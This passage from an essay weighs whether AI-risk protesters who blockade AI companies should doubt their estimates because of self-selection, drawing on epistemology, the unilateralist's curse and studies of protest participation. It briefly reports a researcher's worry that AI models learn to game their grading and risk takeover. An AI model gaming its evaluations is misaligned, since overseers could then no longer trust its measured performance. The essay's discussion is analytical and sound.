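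White thinks that if anything should disturb Cohen, it is that able people at Harvard think he is wrong, and that how he came to be at Oxford adds nothing to that. White also rejects the demand that people prove their own reliability from the outside, since nobody could do this for all her beliefs at once. On this view, the activist can ignore remarks about her friends, but she has to face the many informed people who reject her estimate. The disagreement is enormous. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. So even if White is right that self-selection shouldn't worry her, the disagreement could still call for a large discount.

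In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), the philosopher Katia Vavova argues that the origin of a belief can itself be a cause for concern. She imagines a volunteer who reads some data in a laboratory and becomes convinced that pets help chronically ill old people. The volunteer then learns by email that the experimenters used hidden images to push half the participants towards that conclusion. She can't reason that, because pets do help and she believes they do, she must have been in the half that wasn't manipulated. There is a 50% chance that she misread the data, and she has to judge that chance without relying on the conclusion now in doubt.

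Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. The rule doesn't require anyone to prove that she is reliable, so the mere possibility of bias is no reason to revise. Whether the activist should revise depends on whether people with her history *usually* overrate the danger. If they do, she must lower her estimate of it, and she can't avoid this by going through the arguments for extinction risk again.

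An activist may also have independent reasons to trust her side more than the other. Vavova says that Cohen could have worried less if Harvard's professors had been much more charismatic than Oxford's, since their students would then have been more likely to follow a guru. The activist could say something similar about engineers whose salaries depend on building AI, but it would be harder to say about academics with no stake in the companies.

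*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defends a more permissive view, that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational answer because reasonable people weigh considerations differently. A woman from a religious community might learn that she would have been an atheist if she had grown up elsewhere. If both answers are rational, she may keep her faith, because her upbringing gave her a rational way of weighing the evidence. But she should doubt a conclusion when she has evidence that she reasoned badly, for example if she learns that someone may have drugged her coffee before she did a logic problem.

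Schoenfield argues that the mere risk of being wrong isn't enough reason to give up a belief. She imagines a perfectly rational man who thinks about God alone in a cave, where nobody can influence him. He knows that his evidence makes both belief and disbelief rational. If he sets his own reasoning aside, he has no grounds to expect that his answer is true. If he had to give up his belief for that reason, nobody would be allowed to hold a view on any question where belief and disbelief are both rational, whether or not anything had influenced them.

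The chance that AI will cause a catastrophe looks like a question of this kind, since nobody can measure it. Perhaps 90% is rational for the activist and 10% for her neighbour. But Schoenfield is less sure about beliefs formed later in life, like Cohen's. An adult has settled ways of judging evidence, and a belief picked up from a new circle may clash with them. Someone who joined Stop AI late in life could ask whether her earlier standards would have led her to 90%. If she used to distrust confident forecasts from small groups and now makes an exception for one, Schoenfield's defence doesn't apply to her.

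Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, disputes this defence, arguing that Schoenfield fails to explain why it isn't arbitrary to prefer one rational answer to another. An activist who relies on the defence also has to admit that jurors who put the risk at 10% may be as rational as she is, which is a disadvantage if she hopes to persuade them.

Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* discusses intermediate cases, in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but does not justify giving the belief up. Learning about the influence still gives the believer a reason to address the worry. An activist might have a few long conversations with the most capable sceptic who will talk to her before she settles on any discount.

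### Can reasonable people polarize?

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst disputes an assumption behind the case for a large discount, that something has gone wrong when like-minded people talk themselves into a more extreme view. He largely accepts psychologists' accounts of why people polarize but rejects the conclusion that they shouldn't. He attributes polarization to *ambiguous* evidence, meaning evidence to which the rational response isn't obvious.

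In a newspaper article, Dorst gives the example of reassuring a friend who is waiting to hear about a job. He tells her that the interviewers were excited about her. When she worries that one of them looked unhappy, he says that the man is always grumpy. The good sign is still clear but the bad one is now ambiguous, so she gives the bad one less weight and grows more hopeful. Activists can easily do this for each other. A warning from a famous researcher is a clear sign of danger. If somebody mentions that most engineers seem calm, a friend can reply that most engineers have never studied the question, and cite Field's survey as evidence.

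An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone being unreasonable. An activist and her friends examine twenty arguments against the danger, of which ten are sound and ten contain a serious flaw. She starts by giving each argument a 50% chance of being flawed. She then finds the flaw in five, becomes certain about those, and finds nothing wrong with the other fifteen. If it were clear how to interpret failing to find a flaw, she would give each of these a 33% chance of being flawed, since five of the fifteen are flawed, and her average over all twenty would still be 50%.

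But she can't tell how much her failure means. A suspicion of about 67% is right for the five flawed arguments she couldn't refute, where something seems slightly off, and about 33% is right for the ten sound ones, where nothing does. She is never sure how far to trust her sense of whether something is off. Her average suspicion is now 58%.

Looking has helped her, because she is now more suspicious of the flawed arguments and less suspicious of the sound ones. Dorst counts a change of mind as rational if, roughly, the person could expect to make better decisions with the new evidence than without it. He proves that by this standard predictable polarization can be rational, but only when the evidence is ambiguous. Yet anyone could have predicted that her average would rise. If she never examines the arguments *for* the danger as hard, nothing will offset that rise, and she will end up more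 worried than the arguments warrant.

Many people who think about probability find this hard to accept. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard rule that people can't rationally predict which way their own confidence will move. Under this rule, someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* accepts that the standard theory implies this rule, and concludes that the theory can't account for people who know that an evening with like-minded friends will make them more extreme.

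In an essay for Phenomenal World, Dorst admits he can't establish that people who polarize in real life are being rational. Even if they are, he defends how the activist thinks, not her estimate. An outsider who knows that her meetings always leave her more confident should still subtract the predictable increase. The activist could do much the same by asking her friends to spend an evening attacking the best arguments that AI will cause extinction.

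### Who works at the AI companies

The AI developers the protesters target are also self-selected. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone is less likely to take a job building it, and someone who comes to expect this after joining is more likely to leave, as Coxon did.

Suppose 30 out of 100 equally informed engineers expect a catastrophe. Half of those 30 refuse to work for an AI company, and a third of those who do join later resign. All the unworried engineers join and stay. The company ends up with 80 engineers, ten of them worried. An outsider who polled them would find that one in eight expects a catastrophe, compared with nearly one in three of the original 100. Salaries and shares also give those who remain a reason to find the arguments against worrying convincing.

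In real companies, some people join because they are worried and hope to make the technology safer, and Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic despite his fears. Field's survey is only weak evidence that the industry is calm. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, people in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The industry group was small and didn't consist of staff from the leading companies. It was also less inclined than the academics to think that safety work wastes time.

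An activist may therefore give the calm of company staff less weight than their expertise would otherwise warrant. This removes some of the evidence against her view but doesn't support it. The two selection effects point in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. Academics outside the companies are less exposed to both effects, and their average estimate is far below her 90%.

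### Warnings from outside the activist groups

People who have never chained a door in protest are now saying alarming things about AI too. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to control it.

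Self-selection into Stop AI can't explain these warnings. A protester who hears that someone who helped develop the training methods shares her fear of losing control of AI has a reason to discount that fear less. But Christiano gave no figure in that sentence, and "high" could mean 20% to one listener and 70% to another. A takeover might also leave many people alive, so his warning can't be read directly as a probability of extinction.

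The combined weight of such warnings depends on how independently the speakers reached them. Suppose five researchers sound the alarm, and each is twice as likely to do so if the danger is real. If they worked independently, the odds double five times, and someone who thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real should raise that to 78%. If four of them just took the first one's word, the odds double once, and she should raise it only to 18%.

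The actual warnings fall between those extremes. Christiano argued about AI risk for years with Yudkowsky and others in the same small community that Sempere criticised, though he was usually less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Hubinger worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic. Both share many premises with the protesters' favourite authors, so their agreement on those premises is weaker evidence than it seems. But their work on real models has given them evidence that nobody in that community had when it first became alarmed. Other researchers don't have to accept anybody's philosophy to check whether models game their grading.

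Hinton is closer to an independent source. He spent decades building neural networks and went public with his fears only in 2023, when he left Google. But he had heard other people's arguments by then, and an event named after him is likely to invite speakers who share his concern. Stop AI's members have also been quoting his 20% estimate for some time. To that extent, the credence they are trying to check already reflects his opinion, and they can't count it again when he repeats the warning in Toronto.

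## The case for restricting the action, whatever one believes

A woman who is 90% sure that AI will bring catastrophe could hear both sides of the argument about the discount and remain 90% sure. To decide whether to chain a door shut, she also needs to estimate what the blockade would do, and years of reading about AI have taught her little about how the public reacts to blockades. On the third view, she can keep her belief about AI if she accepts limits on how she acts on it.

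Yudkowsky, who is about as certain as anyone that AI will kill everyone, makes a version of this argument about violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he gives the example of a parent who kills puppies because her child has terminal cancer. However sure she is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. Getting rid of one executive or one company wouldn't stop AI either, since others would buy the same chips and carry on. Yudkowsky adds that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than reduce the number of deaths by 5%.

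He was not writing about blockades, which injure nobody. But if one company's disappearance wouldn't help, blocking its entrance for a day won't either. A blockade can only help by influencing people who hear about it, so the case for one depends on a forecast about public opinion, and being certain about AI doesn't make that forecast more accurate.

Yudkowsky had given another reason for restraint years earlier, in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggested that people evolved to feel righteous when they grab power, so feeling that one is acting for everyone's good is poor evidence that one is. His remedy was to keep certain rules, such as those against murder and cheating one's way to power, even when breaking them seems likely to do good. His argument is harder to apply to someone who sits on a pavement and waits for the police, because she gains very little power,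 though she may gain standing among her friends.

### Why somebody goes ahead

The most precise argument for restraint applies even to people who are unbiased and unselfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom could carry out some act alone. Each estimates how much good or harm the act would do, and some estimates are too high and others too low. If each person acts whenever her own estimate is above zero, the most optimistic person decides for all. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*, because the person most likely to act is the one who most overrates the act. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it was Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few rabbits could do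 little harm, who did so in 1859.

Suppose a blockade would in fact do harm, with a value of −1 on a scale where zero means no effect. Everyone who considers it makes an error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person will think the blockade worthwhile only if her error is greater than +1, and the probability of that, *p*, is 16%. If *N* people consider it independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

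1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance that at least one person commits the harmful act is 58% with five people and 97% with twenty. It rises only because more people have the chance to act, not because anyone's judgment has become worse.

The relevant group is everyone who has seriously considered a blockade, which could be thousands of people, and not just the members of Stop AI. If 2,000 people consider an act with a value of −3, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them will think it's a good idea. So the fact that a few people have blockaded OpenAI is almost no evidence that doing so was wise.

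Wrongly acting also does more damage than wrongly holding back. If the blockade would do good, with a value of +1, at least one of five people will see that more than 99.9% of the time. One person's holding back therefore seldom prevents a good act, since somebody else will usually do it, but it may prevent a bad act that nobody else would have done.

In *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant applied this reasoning to a blockade of OpenAI. The participant imagined many readers considering a blockade. Most decide against it because it might turn OpenAI's engineers against safety work, polarise the issue, prompt news stories about killer robots or make the whole field look crazy. A small minority disagrees and goes ahead. The participant advised that minority to coordinate with a larger group first and listen to its arguments.

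### What a planner could do about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. People in this position should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They suggest several ways of getting there, and the choice makes a large difference. On the assumptions above, with five people, the results are:

| How the five decide | Chance that a harmful act (−1) happens | Chance that a beneficial act (+1) happens |
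|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on her own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One chosen person decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| They hold a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Averaging people's estimates works best because their errors largely cancel. A group planning a blockade would ask people outside it, including some who share its fear but dislike the tactic, to write down what they expect the blockade to achieve before they hear each other's answers. A group that wants to surprise the police can't circulate its plans widely, but it can ask about blockades in general.

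A group can avoid the unilateralist's curse by letting one person decide, even if it chooses that person arbitrarily. Bostrom and colleagues show that letting the tallest person decide would work, because height has nothing to do with optimism. But the group must not choose someone for her enthusiasm, which rules out leaving the decision to the founder who most wants to go ahead.

A group can also defer to a rule, most obviously the law. PauseAI's code of conduct works this way and binds even volunteers who think a particular blockade would do good. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this kind of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought." A rule of obeying the law is easy to follow and requires no meeting, but it would have forbidden every illegal protest in history, good or bad. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that existing institutions can be biased.

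Another option is to act only if most of the people who could do the same would approve. The planner can ask them, or guess. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that people in AI safety have traditionally worked with laboratories and think tanks, partly because they wanted to be taken seriously. If the planner guesses from this that most of them would vote no, then under this rule she should not act. But people also avoid blockades because they have jobs and children and don't want to go to jail. Staying away from a blockade doesn't show that someone thinks it harmful, so the planner should ask people before counting them as opposed.

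Someone who can't consult anybody can still raise her own standard for acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if four people could act, and such acts are as likely to do good as harm, each should act only if she estimates the act's value at about 1 or more, rather than just above zero. The chance that any of the four carries out an act worth −1 then drops from 50% to 9%, while an act worth +1 still happens 94% of the time.

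*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* takes the reasoning further. A careful person sees that her decision matters only if nobody else is going to act. In that case the others must all have concluded that the act is a bad idea, and since she is no wiser than they are, she should hold back. But the others may be holding back for the same reason, and then their failure to act doesn't show what they think of it. The solution is for each person who favours the act to carry it out only some of the time, which is about 15% of the time in a group of fifteen people whose impressions are right 75% of the time.

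A harmful act still happens 43% of the time under that policy, compared with 99% if all fifteen follow their first impression and under 2% if they take a majority vote. Activists won't choose at random whether to act, but it is useful for them to consider why nobody else has acted already, though it is much better to ask the others directly.

### The quarrel over the hunger strikes

The 2025 hunger strikes started an argument of this kind among people who agreed about the danger. Mikhail Samin wrote on a forum that he admired the strikers' courage but wished they had not begun. He thought AI companies would not give in to a few outsiders, and that a hunger strike shows how frightened someone is but not why the fear is justified. He had talked to Reichstadter beforehand and came away thinking Reichstadter was doing what felt proper in an emergency, without a workable plan for how it would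 help.

Samin said that he had risked prison himself and would die for a small reduction in the risk from AI, and he was not asking others to be timid. But he thought that most people who believe they face such a choice are mistaken, because they have misjudged what their sacrifice would achieve. He wanted a strong presumption that they are wrong about this, especially when a community that shares their values disagrees with them about the effects.

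Samin's argument goes further than the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors average zero, whereas Samin thinks people drawn to sacrifice tend to err in the same direction. If he's right, consulting others who are drawn to sacrifice will not help much. His remedy also depends on the wider community being a better judge of protest than the strikers are, and he offers little evidence for that.

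Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to him. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt work on the most powerful models if every other major company agreed to. Samin answered that the companies would never all agree unless the US government made them, so it would be better to ask Hassabis to call for that.

Another participant said that nobody should unilaterally risk other people's lives, but that risking one's own is different. The distinction works for the faster's health, but Samin also feared for the cause's reputation, which everyone in it shares, and one hunger strike can lead to another. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduces Trazzi's opening statement, in which he said he was there in support of Reichstadter. Sheremet then flew from Amsterdam to join Trazzi.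 Reichstadter's decision had thus helped lead two more people to go on hunger strike in another country. Trazzi counted this in the decision's favour, though a critic could call it the most worrying thing about the decision.

The two men agreed to look back at the end of the year. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) offered a 22-minute documentary as his answer, and mentioned coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and support from employees inside DeepMind. That is more attention than many people would have predicted for three men on hunger strike. But it doesn't settle the argument, because Samin worried about what the attention would do, and nobody measured how many people the strikes won over or put off.

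### Warnings that nobody would give

The obvious objection to the principle of conformity is that many admired people broke it. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record showing how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most officials with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, so a general principle of conforming more would mostly stop good acts.

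Bostrom and colleagues reply that history may flatter people who act alone, since their successes are easier to remember than their failures. They also point out that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included people outside the government. They accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm overall, if people in the past were so deferential that the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of defiance. It is hard to say whether the curse has the same effect on AI protest. Prison deters most people, but a small group that admires arrest may reward its members for breaking the law.

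A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* made what seems a better point about Ellsberg. His colleagues had taken part in the conduct that the Pentagon Papers exposed, so their silence didn't reflect an honest judgment of the common good. An AI protester could likewise disregard what OpenAI's employees think about blockading OpenAI. She would find it harder to disregard the safety researchers and PauseAI organisers who share her fears and have nothing to gain from the company.

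She would also give up less by holding back than Ellsberg would have. He couldn't publish the papers without breaking secrecy rules, whereas the protesters outside OpenAI could have given the same warning from the sidewalk. She may answer that nobody pays attention to people on sidewalks. That could be true, but it is a claim about publicity, which other people can check. Another participant in that discussion suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A protester who did so could keep saying that AI will kill everyone while she waited for others to agree about blocking the door.

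### Whom to ask

Consulting others only helps if their errors differ from one's own. Suppose that half the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, such as reading the same material or living in the same house. If five of them average their estimates, the chance that they approve a blockade worth −1 is 10%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Asking more housemates will never bring it below 8%. If the whole group also overrates blockades by one point, the chance of approving the same harmful blockade rises to 50%. Self-selection could produce this kind of shared error.

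Bostrom and colleagues notice a related problem with holding a vote only among people able to carry out an act. Some people can't do it *because* they once considered it, decided it was harmful and never learned how. Someone who thinks blockades are foolish doesn't attend blockade training, so a poll of the attendees would leave her out.

The planner could overcorrect and consult only people who are bound to say no. AI safety researchers know a lot about AI, but most have never organised a protest, and a habit of working quietly with companies may have left them too pessimistic about louder methods. In the discussion below *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a reader who had reviewed protest research put the chance that peaceful protests work at 90% and the chance that violent ones don't at 80%. Another reader objected that academics would hesitate to publish a finding that violence works.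 A blockade is nonviolent but illegal and disruptive, so neither figure applies to it directly. People who have studied disruptive protest and have no stake in AI are probably the best people to ask.

### A chain that police can cut

Bostrom and colleagues mostly illustrate the curse with acts that nobody can take back, such as publishing the recipe for a biological weapon. They say the curse is milder when others can undo the act. People then waste effort undoing it, and some of the harm may happen before anyone notices.

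The February 2025 blockade was very easy to undo, since the police only had to cut a chain, and Kaufmyn later answered for it in court. Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that societies already have institutions that absorb individual mistakes, so not everyone has to be a perfect judge. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later tests exist to catch the dangers. Similarly, police and courts have long experience dealing with people who sit in doorways.

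The prospect of punishment also has some of the same effect as a higher standard. A person who may spend two weeks in jail for a blockade needs to expect more from it before she goes ahead. This only works on people who mind jail, however, and Kaufmyn said before her trial that she was not worried.

The bad impression a blockade makes can outlast the blockade. A critic quoted in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* thinks that blockading an AI company while scientists disagree about the danger will convince no bystander and will make the protesters look like a caricature of doomsayers. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* warns that the more neglected a problem is, the more one person's mistake can change its course. A participant in *Why aren't we engaging in direct action* thought that blockading a fossil fuel company was less risky, because one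 more climate protest after so many is unlikely to set the tone and experts broadly agree that carbon dioxide is harmful.

That argument was stronger before the first blockade than it is now. The public has since seen several blockades, hunger strikes and a trial, so one more short blockade will change its impression less. Organisers can also learn from the earlier blockades, but only if they say beforehand what result would persuade them to stop.

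### Where the curse fits

The unilateralist's curse is a strong argument against sabotage. *Why aren't we engaging in direct action* lists damage to AI computing equipment as a possible tactic, along with peaceful picketing. One person could do such damage in secret, before anyone else had a chance to object, and the backlash would fall on everyone who has warned about AI. Violence has the same features, and would be wrong even without them. The curse also applies to publishing dangerous technical information to prove how dangerous it is. In 1979 the staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published it to protest nuclear secrecy, which they could not have undone if they had turned out to be wrong.

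A leak that reveals a company's misconduct is a harder case. It is just as irreversible, but the colleagues who stay silent may be protecting themselves, so their silence deserves less weight.

The curse applies poorly to sit-ins, especially those that need many people. Suppose twenty people are considering a blockade worth −1, and it can't go ahead unless five of them join. If they judge independently, it has a 20% chance of happening, compared with 97% if any one of them could do it alone. If it needs ten of them, the chance is about one in 2,500. The need to recruit works as a vote, which a lone activist with a chain doesn't have to win. That vote is much easier to win if all the recruits come from one circle of friends. Someone who breaks an order to stay away from a building, as Reichstadter allegedly did, needs no recruits, but most of the harm falls on him.

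The unilateralist's curse fits AI companies better than it fits the people protesting outside them. Several companies can build more powerful AI without the others' consent, and the one that most underrates the danger has the least reason to wait. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for technologies that are new, weakly regulated and have a small chance of causing enormous harm, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. A protester can fairly use this to argue for the law she wants, but it doesn't excuse her from consulting other people about the blockade.

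## What separates those who break the law from those who share their fears

The case for a large discount assumes that an arrest is the last in a series of filters, and that people who overrate the danger pass each one more easily. The people who chain doors shut may be the surest that AI will bring catastrophe, or they may be no surer than thousands of others and simply have friends who are going and no job to lose. Nobody has surveyed the Stop AI protesters to find out, so the evidence has to come from people who share their fear but stay away from blockades, and from older movements in which researchers compared those who took the risk with those who didn't.

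### Frightened people who blockade nothing

As Pho described in Mission Local in December 2026, AI safety advocates talk about an apocalypse, but few of them are open to drastic measures. A cynic would say they don't believe their own warnings.

A survey from February 2026 makes it hard to argue that people who break the law differ from the rest in how likely they think catastrophe is. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees how likely it was that humans would go extinct or permanently lose control of their future before 2100. Of those who replied, 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median answer was 25% and their mean 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The highest answer was 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. By comparison, reporters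 counted four people arrested at Anthropic's doors in November.

These people mostly want to work through institutions. When the organisers asked which fields most needed more resources, the favourites were advocacy, policy, advocacy aimed at companies, and US-China relations.

The figures need some care because the question covered every cause of disaster, not just AI, and combined extinction with a loss of power that people might survive. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%. Critics of the survey complained that the organisers had mostly invited people from one intellectual circle, and one critic listed PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the circles with their own views. If that left out some of the most alarmed people, high estimates of the risk are even more common among those who obey the law than the survey suggests. The survey would be a poor guide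 to what AI researchers in general believe, because almost everyone who attends such a meeting is already worried.

Scientists show a similar gap on climate change. Dablander and colleagues surveyed 9,220 scientists from many disciplines and 115 countries for a paper published in 2024. Most were worried about climate change, but only about one in ten had taken part in civil disobedience. The true share is probably lower, since scientists who care about the climate were presumably more likely to answer.

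Some people make large sacrifices because they fear AI, but don't break the law. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, and Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that the fear was about this decade, which is about as urgent as anything the blockaders have said.

Certainty about the danger might matter less than beliefs about whether blockades work. Suppose a blockade has some small chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% expects a quarter as much benefit from the blockade as someone who is certain, so she would need it to be four times as likely to work to expect the same benefit. But people's guesses about whether blockades work differ by far more than a factor of four. One person might think that sitting in front of a door could start a mass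 movement, while another with the same views about AI thinks it's useless or worse.

Stop AI is on the hopeful side of that disagreement. According to UnHerd, the group says on its website that history shows nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly if enough people cooperate. When Reichstadter began his hunger strike in 2025, he asked people to "act as if this emergency is real", according to the forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*. The appeal assumes that people who believe in the emergency will know how to act on it. A sympathetic reader thought that a strike at Anthropic's entrance might start an argument among its employees, many of whom care about safety. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the post thought the strike would only reach people who already agreed, and suspected that its hidden purpose was to show loyalty to other activists.

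That last remark is an unkind guess about a stranger's motives, but the commenter may be right that people take risks partly because of who else is taking them.

### Who went to Mississippi

In the summer of 1964, a civil rights project called Freedom Summer brought volunteers, many of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to help black residents register to vote. Klansmen murdered three of the project's workers as it began. The volunteers had filled in application forms beforehand, and some applicants never went. The forms gave the sociologist Doug McAdam a rare record of what people were like before they decided whether to take the risk.

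McAdam compared 720 Freedom Summer applicants who went to Mississippi with 241 who withdrew. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to others who were going. He argues that sharing a movement's values makes people open to joining, while their past activism and their friends get them to act on those values.

Personal ties to activists could help explain which of the people who fear AI break the law. Many people in San Francisco are frightened of AI, but few of them have shared a house in West Oakland with the people planning the next blockade. Someone who did would hear about it early, know who would be sitting next to her, and have to explain to her housemates if she decided not to go.

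But McAdam's comparison can't show that belief is unimportant. Everyone in it had applied to spend a summer in Mississippi, so presumably they all cared a great deal about civil rights. Strong beliefs might be necessary for applying and still do little to predict which applicants went. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score the most, because short people seldom become professionals.

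### Grievance and hope in the sit-ins

Measuring how belief affects participation requires a sample that includes people who never considered joining. Biggs's *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why* reanalyses a 1962 survey of 255 students at black colleges in the American South, about a quarter of whom had taken part in sit-ins against segregation. The sit-ins were much riskier than sitting outside OpenAI. One in three participants faced insults, threats or assault, and police arrested one in six.

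Belief mattered a good deal. The survey asked students to rate how race relations had been five years earlier, on a scale from the worst imaginable to the best. Biggs estimated that a typical student had a 26% chance of joining the sit-ins if they chose the middle of the scale and a 52% chance if they chose the worst rating.

Social ties had a more mixed effect than McAdam's work suggests. Students in cities with churches in the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's network, were more likely to protest than students elsewhere (45% against 24%). Living in a dormitory made no clear difference. Students who often went to church were less likely to protest than those who seldom went (45% against 73%). Ties to people who are protesting seem to draw others into protest, while ties to people who aren't can keep them busy with something else.

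The most useful finding for the AI case is that more hopeful students were more likely to join the protests. Students who thought that fewer than half of southern whites wanted strict segregation had a 55% chance of joining, compared with 35% for those who thought most did. Only one in six protesters believed that a majority of southern whites wanted strict segregation, when about two-thirds did. Underestimating the opposition made the protesters more willing to act. One student from Alabama later said that he had expected the other side to give in, and that he might never have joined if he had known how hard it would be.

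The sit-ins selected people who were angrier and people who were more hopeful than average. Judging by the survey, the hopeful students were wrong about white opinion, but the anger at segregation was justified. The mistake about white opinion didn't make the sit-ins a bad idea, since many campaigns outside the Deep South soon led to negotiations or desegregation. If AI protest works the same way, the protesters' estimate of what a blockade will achieve is the belief that most needs checking.

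The parallel is weak in one respect, because the students were rating conditions they lived under, whereas an AI protester is forecasting something that hasn't happened. Forecasts are much easier to get wrong, so selection for strong views could do more damage among AI protesters.

The survey also took place after most of the sit-ins, so protest could have changed what the students believed. Biggs doubts that this explains much, because being shouted at by hostile whites is unlikely to persuade a student that whites support her. He also cites a study of West Germans in the late 1980s that interviewed the same people more than once. Earlier protest had made them more optimistic but hadn't increased their grievances, and both optimism and grievances made them more likely to protest later.

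### Strangers in the road

Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group, is closer to Stop AI in its message. It too warns of extinction and invites arrest. In April 2019 its supporters occupied four sites in central London, and police arrested 1,076 people. For *A New Climate Movement?*, Saunders, Doherty and Hayes (2020) interviewed 303 participants in that protest and another that October. They also received 232 completed questionnaires and gathered information on 213 people police charged after the April protest.

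Saunders and her colleagues found no core group of habitual lawbreakers among Extinction Rebellion's protesters. About one in ten had never been on a demonstration before, twice the share at ordinary climate marches a decade earlier. The researchers also watched 144 cases in court. The court discussed past convictions only in the 94 cases where the defendant pleaded guilty, and only two of those defendants had earlier convictions for protest. One defendant, a 60-year-old former midwife, said she had never joined a protest before Extinction Rebellion.

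Friends had not talked most of them into it either. Only 19% said that somebody had specifically asked them to take part, and about a fifth came alone. At one hearing, police film showed a man and a woman sitting next to each other in the road when police arrested them. They had been strangers, and recognised each other only when the court played the film. Saunders and colleagues point out that recruiting so few people through friends is unusual, since older research on risky protest, including McAdam's, found that strong ties to other activists did much to draw people in.

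Defendants did differ from the wider crowd in age. People aged 65 or over made up 8% of the protesters but 15% of the defendants. One woman born in 1944 told the court that retired people should act on behalf of the young, who can't risk a criminal record. The protesters also included many students, part-time workers and self-employed people, who can more easily find time for a protest and a trial. Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, fits this pattern and would have much less to lose than a 30-year-old engineer with the same fear and a visa to renew.

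Stop AI probably resembles Freedom Summer more than it does Extinction Rebellion, because a handful of people planning to chain a door need to trust each other more than strangers joining a crowd of thousands do. The larger protest at Anthropic in November 2026 was somewhere in between. If such protests grow, personal ties will probably matter less for who joins, and having the time will matter more.

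The climate study recorded frustration, worry and anger, and found that nearly everyone felt a moral duty to act, but it did not measure how probable the protesters thought a catastrophe was. So although it can show that many lawbreakers were new to protest, it can't show whether they were surer of disaster than the people who signed a petition and stayed at home.

### Lawbreaking that came before AI

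Reichstadter had broken the law for a cause before he co-founded Stop AI. Goldman reports that in 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed to the top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest the Supreme Court's decision on *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. In both cases he used a chain and accepted the risk of arrest.

His certainty about AI can't explain what he did about abortion. He is evidently willing to physically obstruct things he thinks are terribly wrong, and AI became one of those things. This counts against the idea that only an inflated estimate of extinction risk could have led him to chain OpenAI's door shut, since a person with his temperament might have done so at a credence of 30%.

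Someone suspicious of him could take the same history as a sign that he is quick to see emergencies. The trait that makes him willing to act may also make him likely to overrate the danger. The abortion protest is weak evidence for this, because the threat to abortion rights was real and the Court did overturn *Roe*. A record of similar protests over disasters that never came would be more worrying.

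Kaufmyn had several reasons besides extinction to sit in front of OpenAI's door, so she needed less certainty about any one of them. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but neither seems to have acted because of extreme confidence in a single belief.

### When the doubters go home

Selection continues after people join, because some of them leave. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) compared this to a way physicists cool a gas. They hold the atoms in a trap that only the fastest can escape. Each atom that escapes takes more than its share of the energy, so the remaining gas gets colder. In a group, the members with the most doubts are the most likely to leave after a scandal or a setback, so those who remain have fewer doubts on average.

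Suppose a group of ten has the following credences that AI will cause a catastrophe:

20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 95%.

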